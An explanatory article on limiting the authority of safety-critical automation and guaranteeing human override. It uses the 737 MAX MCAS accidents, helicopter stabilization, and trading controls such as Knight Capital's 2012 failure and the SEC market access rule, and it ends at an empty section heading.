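# Bounded authority and guaranteed override in safety-critical automation

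## What the 737 MAX accidents showed about overriding automation

Safety-critical automation is machinery and software controlling something that can kill people when it goes wrong, such as an airliner, a car, a train, a factory press, a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor. Engineers in these fields follow two rules when they hand part of the work to a computer. Bounded authority means that they limit what the computer can do on its own. Guaranteed override means that the people in charge always have a control that takes precedence over the computer. Both rules exist because automation will sometimes be wrong, and a person can correct an error only if it stays small and slow enough.

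Most such automation runs as a control loop, like cruise control in a car. A sensor measures the car's speed, a computer compares it with the speed the driver chose, and an actuator, the part that produces the physical effect, opens or closes the throttle. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The driver watches from outside the loop and can step in.

The *authority* of the automation is the most it can do to the thing it controls, in size, speed or duration. For cruise control, this includes how hard and for how long it can accelerate the car. An *override* is a human action that takes precedence over the automation's command, whether or not it also switches the automation off. A driver who presses the accelerator to pass a truck overrides cruise control, which takes over again when the driver lifts off. *Disengagement* switches the function off,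 so it issues no more commands. Touching the brake pedal does this. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For a car, that usually means standing still, off the road. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so the US airworthiness rules require "continued safe flight and landing" after a failure. The phrase recurs in the rules reproduced in *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an analysis on the US Senate commerce committee's website.

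The difference between overriding automation and disengaging it mattered a great deal on the 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing began delivering in 2017. Two crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The pilots on the first flight that crashed had a working override and used it at least 34 times.

### Pitch control and the reason for MCAS

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls: the airflow separates from it and it loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, which swing to line up with the passing air.

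Two kinds of surface at the tail tilt the nose up or down. The elevators are hinged panels that follow the pilot's control column, so pulling back raises the nose. They are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing that pivots as a whole. Pilots use the stabilizer for trim, which spares them from having to pull on the column for minutes at a time. When the pilot presses a switch on the control wheel, an electric motor turns the stabilizer and the force on the column fades. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in one-degree units, where 4 is level with the fuselage and 0 is the full nose-down position. Once the stabilizer is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot compensate, however hard the pilot pulls.

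Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and further forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall. To fix this, Boeing added flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the stabilizer nose-down at high angles of attack so that the pilot had to pull harder. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, gives a second reason for MCAS: it made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch to it.

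The original MCAS ran only when a pilot was flying by hand, with the flaps (panels that extend from the wing at low speed) retracted and the angle of attack above a threshold. It then turned the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, depending on the angle and the speed. At the rate KNKT gives, 0.81 degrees in three seconds, a full command took a little over nine seconds. When the angle of attack fell, MCAS put the stabilizer back. The pilot could interrupt MCAS at any moment with the trim switch, but doing so also reset it. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS issued a new command.

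This is reasonable in a real approach to a stall, where the angle of attack is high only briefly before the nose comes down. But if a sensor is stuck on a high reading, MCAS never returns the stabilizer to its earlier position, and every press of the trim switch resets it to command the nose down again.

### The accident flights

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the crew faced repeated nose-down commands. They stopped them with the cutout switches, which remove power from the stabilizer motor, and then trimmed by turning a wheel by hand. Their maintenance entry did not mention the stall warning or their use of the switches. The next morning the aircraft took off again as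 Lion Air 610, with 189 people on board.

The stall warning, a motor that shakes the control column, started as the nose lifted and ran for most of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. Just under two minutes after liftoff, the flaps fully retracted and automatic trim ran nose-down for ten seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds. On earlier 737s, that pull would have cut off the nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled this cutoff only while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to move the stabilizer nose-down while a pilot is pulling. As a result, pulling back, the most instinctive override on the aircraft, no longer stopped MCAS.

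The crew extended the flaps again, which suspended MCAS, and retracted them less than three minutes later. MCAS then repeatedly trimmed nose-down for a few seconds, the captain used the switch to trim back up, and about five seconds after he released it MCAS trimmed down again. In one early cycle, six seconds of nose-down trim took the stabilizer to 4.67 units, and eight seconds on the captain's switch brought it back to 6.27. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots between the last flap retraction and the end of the recording. The captain could keep control as long as the stabilizer stayed above about 5 units.

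At 23:30:48 UTC, the captain asked the first officer to take over but didn't mention how much he had been trimming. The first officer had been busy with checklists and the radio. His trim inputs were shorter than the captain's.

| Time (UTC) | Stabilizer command | Duration | Position afterwards | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, nose down | 8 s | 3.4 units | – |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up | 1 s | 3.5 units | – |
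| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose down | about 3 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 23:31:17 | First officer, nose up | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 units | – |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose down | 8 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose up | 2 s | 1.3 units | – |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose down | 4 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 23:31:46 | First officer, nose up | 2 s | – | – |
| 23:31:53 | MCAS, nose down | to end of recording | – | – |

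In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed it back up for ten. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, more than the 75 pounds US rules allow for a short two-handed effort, and the aircraft kept descending. The recording stopped at 23:31:54, and everyone on board died.

The trim switches let a pilot stop or reverse MCAS at any time, but not keep it stopped. If MCAS moves the stabilizer *d* degrees nose-down in each cycle and the pilot moves it back *u* degrees, then after *n* cycles the stabilizer is *n* × (*d* − *u*) degrees further nose-down. The captain kept *u* close to *d* for more than five minutes. The first officer did not, and four cycles were enough to lose control of the airplane.

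Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after takeoff, its angle-of-attack reading became wrong and the left stall warning came on, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2019) from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB). EAIB's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS based on the bad reading (as given in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*).

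The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disputed parts of that report. Its investigators concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. They also called the finding on missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator four months before the crash. Even if both objections are correct, the design was flawed. Two different events, a bird strike and a bad calibration, each led through a single sensor to the same repeated command. An airline that had received the information still lost an aircraft, which suggests that telling people about MCAS was not enough.

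### Four separate faults

The FAA review lists the faults in MCAS separately. This is useful because each fault breaks a different general principle, and correcting one leaves the others in place.

Automation that can cause harm should not act on a measurement that nothing else confirms. MCAS took its angle of attack from one vane, though the aircraft carried two. On Lion Air 610 the other vane was working, and a simple comparison would have exposed the 21-degree gap during the takeoff roll. Angle-of-attack failures are rare, but Boeing had reason to expect them. KNKT cites 25 stall-warning activations on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly from such failures.

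Each automated action should also be small enough that the person's own controls can still compensate for it. Boeing first capped each MCAS command at 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, then raised the cap to 2.5 degrees when flight tests showed that MCAS needed more at low speed. The stabilizer can travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, so two uncorrected commands could reach the stop. Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation covered only the 0.6-degree command. Each command also moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, regardless of how much elevator the pilot had left.

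A smaller step would not have been enough protection, because nothing limited the number of steps. At the original 0.6 degrees, seven uncorrected commands would have covered the same 4.2 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation during development, but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would fully trim out each command. A limit on automation has to cover the cumulative effect of its actions as well as the size of each one.

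The remaining fault was relying on the crew to recognize the problem quickly, and the other faults largely depended on it. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, so it classed an unwanted activation as "Major", a category below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic". According to KNKT, a Major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours and a Hazardous one only once in 10 million. KNKT put the actual rate of sensor failure on the MAX at roughly one in a million hours, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single event. If it is anywhere near right, a single sensor was reliable enough for the Major category but failed about ten times too often for the Hazardous one. The assumption about pilots therefore made the single sensor acceptable on paper.

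This may also explain why the sources seem to disagree on whether MCAS was legal, since the design complied only if one assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. KNKT says that, given the assumptions about crew response, relying on one sensor met all the certification requirements. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* lists it as a breach of the rule that an aircraft must survive any single failure "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength".

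The real crew had a harder task than the imagined one. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The faulty sensor that triggered it also set off the stall warning and corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude, so one fault looked like several. And because MCAS stopped and started, it did not resemble the continuous stabilizer runaway that pilots had a procedure for. KNKT lists weak handling, poor use of checklists and poor communication among the contributing factors, and the captain's long stretch of successful trimming shows that the aircraft could be controlled. But a design is fragile if its safety depends on someone diagnosing an unfamiliar fault in seconds. The previous evening's crew took three minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to find the solution.

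## Limits on how much automation can do

The crew that brought the Lion Air aircraft home on the evening before the crash needed several minutes to find the right switches. Pilots have that long only if the automation, at its worst, does less than they can hold off in the meantime. Engineers can write this condition as an inequality:

*largest effect of the automation + margin ≤ largest effect the person can produce with the controls in hand*

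The controls in hand are those the person is already holding, such as a control column or a steering wheel. A switch on another panel does not count, because the person has to work out what is wrong before reaching for it. The margin allows for anything else the person must do at the same time, such as climbing away from the ground.

Size, rate and duration all affect the left side of the inequality. An actuator that moves at rate *r* for time *t* travels *r* × *t*, up to its permitted travel, *L*. If *L* is small enough, the inequality holds however long the fault lasts, even if nobody notices it. Otherwise, it holds only until *r* × *t* grows too big, and somebody has to act before then, though a slower rate gives them more time.

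### Limiting travel, speed and force

Helicopters can use a travel limit and a speed limit side by side. *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response* (Key and Heffley, 2002) describes the usual arrangement in US Army helicopters of the time. A fast actuator made small corrections to steady the aircraft without moving the pilot's stick. It moved at about 100% of full control travel per second, but could go only about 10% either way. If it failed "hardover", it would run to its limit in about a tenth of a second and stay there. Pilots can't react that quickly, but they didn't need to, because they still had 90% of the control to counter the 10%.

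A slower actuator handled trim. It could move the controls through their whole range, but only at about 10% per second, and it also moved the stick, so the pilot felt it. Three seconds of runaway would use up 30% of the range, so this actuator was safe only if the pilot was attentive.

Autopilots often limit force rather than how far they can move the controls. In many designs, the motor drives the control cables through a slip clutch, whose surfaces slide past each other when the pilot pulls harder than a set amount. Others cap the motor's torque electronically. In either case, the pilot can override the autopilot by exerting more force than its limit. *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, a section of the US government's online rulebook, the eCFR, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot in a large helicopter. A slip clutch still lets the autopilot move a control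 through its full range, so it helps only if the pilot notices the movement and pulls against it.

The simplest travel limit is a mechanical stop, a solid piece that blocks the moving part. No software fault can shift it, but it often allows too much movement. The stops on an airliner's stabilizer must allow every trim setting a pilot might need, and on the 737 MAX that range included positions the elevators could not counteract.

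On Boeing jets from the 707 onward, switches stopped the trim motor once the pilot had moved the column far enough against it, according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a blog analysis of the accident reports. If the switch was set at half of the column's travel, the pilot still had the other half available when the trim stopped, whatever had caused the runaway. Boeing disabled this cutoff while MCAS was active.

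### What US rules require after a failure

Section 25.672 of the US airworthiness standards has applied the same idea to large airplanes since 1970. It covers any automatic system that an airplane needs to meet the handling requirements, including MCAS. *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (FAA, 2022) requires a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The pilot must be able to make the initial correction "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength", by switching off the system or the failed part, or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. The manufacturer must also show that after any single failure the airplane is safely controllable at the worst approved speed and altitude for that failure, and that it can continue flying and land.

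A single failure must be considered, however unlikely it is. Airbus and Bombardier asked the FAA to exclude extremely improbable single failures from a related rule on airframe loads, but the FAA (2024) refused, citing its long-standing practice.

The section sets no numerical limit on travel or force. A manufacturer can comply by giving the automation little authority, or by giving it a lot and arguing that pilots will respond in time. Boeing took the second approach with MCAS. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* argues that the original design also violated this section, because one failed sensor led to unsafe flight.

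Boeing also rated an unwanted activation in some conditions outside the normal range of flight as Hazardous, which allows one failure in 10 million hours. It then assumed a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in those conditions, and so treated one MCAS failure in 10,000 hours as acceptable there. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the FAA convened with nine foreign regulators, objected to this calculation. In passages that Satcom Guru reproduces, the panel wrote that the one-in-a-thousand figure is meant to help choose flight-test cases and does not support such a use. The objection seems right, since the section requires control at the critical speed and altitude, however rarely the airplane is there.

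### How MCAS outgrew its safety analysis

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees in tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer is less effective at low speed and must move further to have the same effect on the nose. The maximum at high speed stayed close to the original, at 0.65 degrees.

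Each degree of stabilizer produces less force in slower air, so more degrees did not mean a proportionally stronger push. But the elevators weaken too, so countering 2.5 degrees of stabilizer takes roughly four times as much elevator movement as countering 0.6 degrees. The panel's report, JATR (2019), asks whether poor communication helped these consequences go unaddressed as MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

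Boeing reassessed the hazard after the change and kept the same rating without a new simulator test at low speed. According to KNKT, Boeing's reason was that three seconds of stabilizer movement would not reach the new maximum. In that time, MCAS moves the stabilizer less than a third of that maximum. Boeing's analysis thus treated the pilot's expected reaction as the limit on MCAS, and the software's own limit had little effect on the result.

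Section 25.255, which covers out-of-trim airplanes, also requires the airplane to remain controllable after the trim has run for three seconds at its normal rate. The pilot must be able to pull out of a dive at 1.5 g with no more than 125 pounds of force. Boeing tested this with 0.6 degrees of mistrim, based on the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second rather than the MCAS rate of 0.27. The assumption was fairly safe while pulling on the column stopped the trim, but on the MAX the pilot also had to press the trim switch.

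### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not Boeing data. Suppose each degree of nose-down stabilizer produces 10 units of pitching moment, the turning effect on the nose. Each degree of elevator produces 2 units the other way, and the elevator can move 20 degrees, so the pilot can produce 40 units at most. Keep 10 of those as a margin for maneuvering. If *s* is the stabilizer's distance from its trimmed position, the inequality becomes:

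10 × *s* + 10 ≤ 40, so *s* ≤ 3 degrees

Suppose also that the pilot has to pull 4 pounds for each degree of elevator.

| Stabilizer out of trim | Nose-down moment | Elevator needed | Elevator left | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6° (one early MCAS command) | 6 | 3° | 17° | 12 lb |
| 2.5° (one later command) | 25 | 12.5° | 7.5° | 50 lb |
| 3.0° (limit with margin) | 30 | 15° | 5° | 60 lb |
| 4.0° (limit without margin) | 40 | 20° | 0° | 80 lb |
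| 5.0° (two later commands) | 50 | 25° | none, 10 units short | – |

After one large nose-down trim command, the pilot can still control the aircraft but has to pull uncomfortably hard on the column. After two, the nose drops even with the column all the way back. Investigators saw a similar pattern in a simulator after the Lion Air crash. Countering one automatic trim activation took a significant pull, and after two without retrimming, a participant called the force "too heavy".

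A pilot can reach the limit of their strength before the elevator reaches its stop. In the example, the pull passes the 75-pound limit for short-term effort slightly before that point. The limit for long-term effort is 10 pounds, according to the regulations that KNKT reprints, and countering even the 0.6-degree command takes more force than that. The size of the command a pilot can counter therefore depends on how long they must keep pulling.

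### The redesigned command limit

Boeing's redesign still allows a single MCAS command of up to 2.5 degrees but limits where the stabilizer can end up. The software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates and keeps comparing the current position with it. If the difference reaches a set limit, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with speed trim, a related function that moves the stabilizer as the airspeed changes. According to the FAA, this limit leaves enough elevator for the crew to hold level flight with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches.

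A limit on total displacement keeps many small commands from adding up to a large one. In the example, a 3-degree limit would stop a run of uncorrected 0.6-degree commands after the fifth, while some elevator travel remained. Boeing separately changed the software so that MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, so the FAA does not expect the position limit to take effect.

The reference position resets after one continuous minute on autopilot, or after five continuous minutes of manual flight below the angle of attack that triggers MCAS. The limit protects the crew only if the airplane was close to trim when the software recorded the reference position, and the waiting period gives the pilots or the autopilot time to trim the airplane.

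Pulling on the column still does not stop a nose-down MCAS command, but the pilot is guaranteed to have enough elevator left afterwards to counter it. This is less intuitive than the old cutoff, though it does not require the pilot to diagnose the problem quickly.

### When a tight limit gets in the way

A small enough cap on authority would make almost any automation safe if it failed, but would sometimes also make it useless. Boeing raised MCAS's first cap for this reason. In the Army helicopters, the 10% cap restricted the automation to damping rotation. Holding the helicopter at the angle the pilot selects helps most when flying with night-vision goggles on a moonless night, but it takes nearly as much authority as the pilot has. In those conditions, pilots lose the fine visual texture that reveals a slow drift, and can hit the ground or an obstacle without noticing that they are drifting.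 The cap therefore reduced the danger from automation failures but left pilots more exposed to unnoticed drift.

Key and Heffley tried to solve this without increasing the fast actuator's authority. In a NASA simulator set up as a UH-60 Black Hawk, they split the work between the fast, short-travel actuator and the slow, full-range one. As the fast actuator neared its limit, the software gradually withdrew the attitude-holding part of its command. Pilots rated the helicopter better, especially around the hover, and its response stayed predictable in moderately aggressive maneuvers. This recovered only part of the lost function.

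Reaching the limit of automation's authority can itself be hazardous. The US Army's Apache manual, *TM 1-1520-238-10*, warns that the stabilizing actuators may reach their limit over time, causing the helicopter to lose attitude and hover hold. It tells pilots to monitor the controls at all times. If an aircraft is unstable without automatic stabilization, reaching the limit can abruptly change its handling just when the pilot is maneuvering hardest.

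The MAX's limit has the same weakness in principle, because it works by switching MCAS off. Commenters on the redesign, including families of people killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, questioned whether an airplane that needs MCAS to meet the rules is still safe without it. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that an airplane can land safely without meeting every handling standard. Without MCAS, the column does not become as heavy as it should at high angles of attack, but the pilot can still push it forward and lower the nose. The FAA therefore accepts losing MCAS after one failure, which it would not accept for a function the airplane needs continuously to stay in the air.

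### A second computer to check the first

The new limit is software that runs in the same flight control computers that issue the trim commands. A damaged processor could fail to apply the limit or calculate it wrongly. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), simulator testing for the redesign exposed a possible failure of this kind in a computer's processor and memory. The FAA considered the failure extremely remote, but a crew would have had to react promptly to survive it.

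Boeing responded by adding a cross-computer trim monitor. The MAX has two flight control computers, each with two processing lanes. One computer controls the trim while the other stands by. The standby computer receives the same data and calculates what the trim command should be. Each computer compares the commands both are sending with its own calculation, and a counter adds up the time they disagree.

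When the total reaches one second, the computer that detected the disagreement takes over speed trim and MCAS. It also signals the other computer's first lane, which blocks trim commands from the suspect second lane. If the autopilot was running on the suspect computer, it disconnects with a warning, and the crew cannot re-engage it there. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree in one second. A pilot who takes four seconds to respond would allow more than one degree of movement.

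The blocking depends on a few hardware switches, so the computers test them at power-up and after every landing. A warning light also comes on once the airplane has slowed down on the ground, in case the failed computer cannot report its own fault.

Because the standby computer works from the same data, the monitor can detect bad calculations but not bad measurements. A false angle of attack would make both computers produce the same wrong answer. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail or give wrong results at once. A mistake in the software that both computers run could have the same effect. The monitor also pauses in some modes, including automatic landings on airplanes whose autopilot can keep working after a failure.

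Using fully separate data can cause false alarms. During test flights of the new software, small differences between the two computers' inputs set off a warning light when nothing had failed. Boeing revised the software. To reduce false alarms from a related monitor, it had the standby computer use the active computer's elevator commands directly. The two computers then agreed more often, but a fault could spread from one to the other in a new way, so Boeing added another monitor to check the shared signal.

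## Limits on how often automation can act

MCAS could overcome a pilot's corrections without exceeding its limit for a single command. Suppose each command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees. Each cycle adds a net one degree of nose-down trim, so after four cycles the stabilizer is 4 degrees out of position. Each command takes about nine seconds, each correction 7.5, and the wait before the next command five, so four cycles take about a minute and a half.

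Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would trim out each command completely, so it did not account for any trim left over. Boeing's simulator tests never included repeated activation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the captain of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 undid only part of MCAS's first nose-down command. The captain fully countered the second, but the airplane was still out of trim. The crew then apparently cut power to the trim motor and later restored it. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder logged two momentary nose-up inputs from the pilots' trim switches. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

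### One command per event

With the sensor stuck high, the original MCAS would have issued only one command unless the pilot used the trim switch. Using the switch to correct that command reset MCAS and allowed it to issue another.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS allows one activation per high angle-of-attack event. According to the FAA, MCAS can activate only if the measured angle rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. It can activate again only after the angle has dropped "sufficiently below" the threshold. Without that gap, a reading that hovered around the threshold could re-arm and trigger MCAS repeatedly.

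Requiring the reading to rise through the threshold also limits how many commands a broken sensor can cause. If the reading is already stuck high when the flaps retract, it never crosses the threshold and MCAS does nothing. If it jumps to a high value later in the flight, it crosses once and can cause at most one command.

The pilot's trim switch now pauses MCAS without resetting it. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may continue if the angle of attack is still high and rising, but its total nose-down trim for the event cannot exceed one full command. If MCAS trims 1 degree nose-down, the pilot trims 0.4 degrees back, and MCAS adds another 0.5 degrees, then 1.5 degrees count toward that limit. Once the angle of attack falls, MCAS removes only the last 0.5 degrees, which returns the stabilizer to where the pilot left it.

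A fall in the angle of attack is a better reset condition than a press of the trim switch because it indicates that the approach to a stall has ended, while the press shows only that the pilot wanted a different trim position. But a faulty angle-of-attack vane that swung between high and low readings could still re-arm MCAS repeatedly, so Boeing added a filter for oscillating signals. The limit on total stabilizer movement remains as a backstop.

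### Latches and who may reset them

A *latch* is logic that keeps a function stopped until someone deliberately resets it or a stated condition clears. An emergency stop button that stays down until someone releases it is a mechanical example. A lockout is a stricter latch that holds for the rest of an operation. For example, the new software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and records a fault for the mechanics if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree too much.

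The original MCAS also effectively had a latch, since it stopped after one command. The latch was weak because in an emergency pilots were bound to use the control that released it, without knowing that it did so.

Some limits reset on a schedule. Matrix Executions (2022), a brokerage, caps the total value of each client's daily orders and restores the full allowance overnight. This works for rationing normal use, but it can restore the allowance before anyone has fixed a fault.

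A person can look for the cause before resetting, but may be impatient to get back to work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) takes this into account for algorithmic trading, in which software decides details of an order such as its timing or price. Firms must count how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a set number of repetitions, the system must shut itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorize it. The exception must be temporary and apply to one specific trade.

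| Limit | What resets it | Evidence that the fault is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS, after one command | Pilot releases the trim switch, then five seconds pass | None |
| Redesigned MCAS, after one command | Angle of attack falls well below the threshold | Good, if the sensors work |
| Redesigned MCAS, after sensors disagree | Nothing during that flight | Mechanics can investigate on the ground |
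| Matrix Executions' daily cap | Overnight reset | None |
| European limit on repeated trading | Designated staff member | Depends on what that person checks |

A crew in the air can't wait for a second department to approve a reset. The airplane can land safely without MCAS, so the software can lock MCAS out for the whole flight. Nobody then has to decide under pressure whether to turn it back on.

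### The token bucket

Some software needs to act thousands of times a day, so a latch after every action would make it useless. Engineers can instead limit how often it acts, often with a token bucket. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per minute. Each action uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the system delays or rejects the action.

Over a period of *T* minutes, the software can use the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, at most *B*, and those added since, at most *r* × *T*. This gives:

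*number of actions ≤ B + r × T*

In a token bucket, *B* sets the largest burst and *r* sets the long-run rate. The new MCAS rule resembles a bucket that holds a single token and refills when the angle of attack falls, rather than at a fixed rate.

A hypothetical program buys shares in orders of up to $10,000, with a burst size of *B* = 20 orders and a refill rate of *r* = 5 orders per minute. If it malfunctions and buys as fast as it can, it can place at most 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 orders in ten minutes, worth up to $700,000. In 45 minutes it can place at most 245, worth up to $2.45 million. If the staff need ten minutes to notice and stop the program, the firm has to be able to cope with up to $700,000 of unwanted shares. If it can't, it should lower the burst size, the refill rate or the order size, or find a way to respond faster.

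A counter that resets to zero every minute gives a weaker guarantee than a limit that applies to any 60-second period. With a cap of 60 actions per minute, the counter lets software take 60 actions in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next.

Someone outside the firm can also apply a rate limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to cap the number of orders each member sends per second, and that cap still applies if a member's own controls fail.

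### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router so that customers could use a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares to determine when Power Peg should stop, and never retested Power Peg after the change.

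When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced millions of child orders and 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

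The average execution was only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped very little. As with MCAS, the harm came from repetition. Each customer order led to nearly 19,000 executions on average.

Knight had several chances to stop the trading sooner:

- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
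- Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account at the open. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second.
- The monitoring screen did not show the limits or generate alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.
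- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

An ordinary rate limit might not have helped much. The router normally handled at least 1% of US share trading, so a cap loose enough for a busy day could have let many bad orders through. Comparing the shares sent out with the shares customers had ordered would have been a much more sensitive check. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customer orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

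### The SEC's market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and the first compliance date was in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires firms to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The firm must apply the price and size limits either order by order or over a short period. The rule sets no dollar amounts,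 so each firm chooses its own limits.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Otherwise, a customer trading through the broker's connection could loosen the limits meant to contain its own mistakes. As a narrow exception, a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows more about the person placing the order. The broker may not hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible even for the checks it does hand over. It must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

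Knight's chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. In its reviews, the firm had checked that existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Most of the controls were upstream of the router, where they received 212 ordinary orders. The SEC concluded that Knight also needed a check immediately before orders left for the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

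The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, tells supervisors that firms should check the running total of child orders against the original order, in case the software gets stuck in a loop. It adds that limits on individual child orders are not enough.

### Blocked actions and slow accumulation

A limit on repetition can block an action that someone needs. If the redesigned MCAS has used its full allowance and the angle of attack stays high, it cannot add more nose-down trim, even if the danger is real. In trading, the European cap on messages counts cancellations as well as new orders. A malfunctioning program could therefore use up the allowance and leave the firm unable to cancel the orders the program had just sent. A separate allowance for cancellations would avoid this but would add another limit to set and test.

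Firms can also give people some flexibility before a limit takes full effect. ESMA recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader who is nearing a limit and require a deliberate step to continue. "Hard blocks" apply at a higher level, and traders cannot override them on their own or get around them by splitting an order.

Temporary increases to a limit have to be reversed. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that changed limits during the day without proper approval or did not ensure that temporary increases expired. It also criticizes firms for relying on separate controls without looking at the total across them. Ten connections, each with its own token bucket, can together carry out ten times as many actions as one.

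A slow enough fault will never reach a rate limit. Suppose the invented share-buying program places four bad orders a minute instead of buying as fast as it can. Its bucket refills at five tokens a minute, so the program never runs out. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, it places 1,560 orders worth up to $15.6 million. A cap on the total would stop the program, but if the cap resets every night, it can continue the next morning.

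Software changes can build up in the same way. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations, each too minor to require a new test, can substantially change a trading program's behavior without anyone testing the result.

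## Checking the inputs automation acts on

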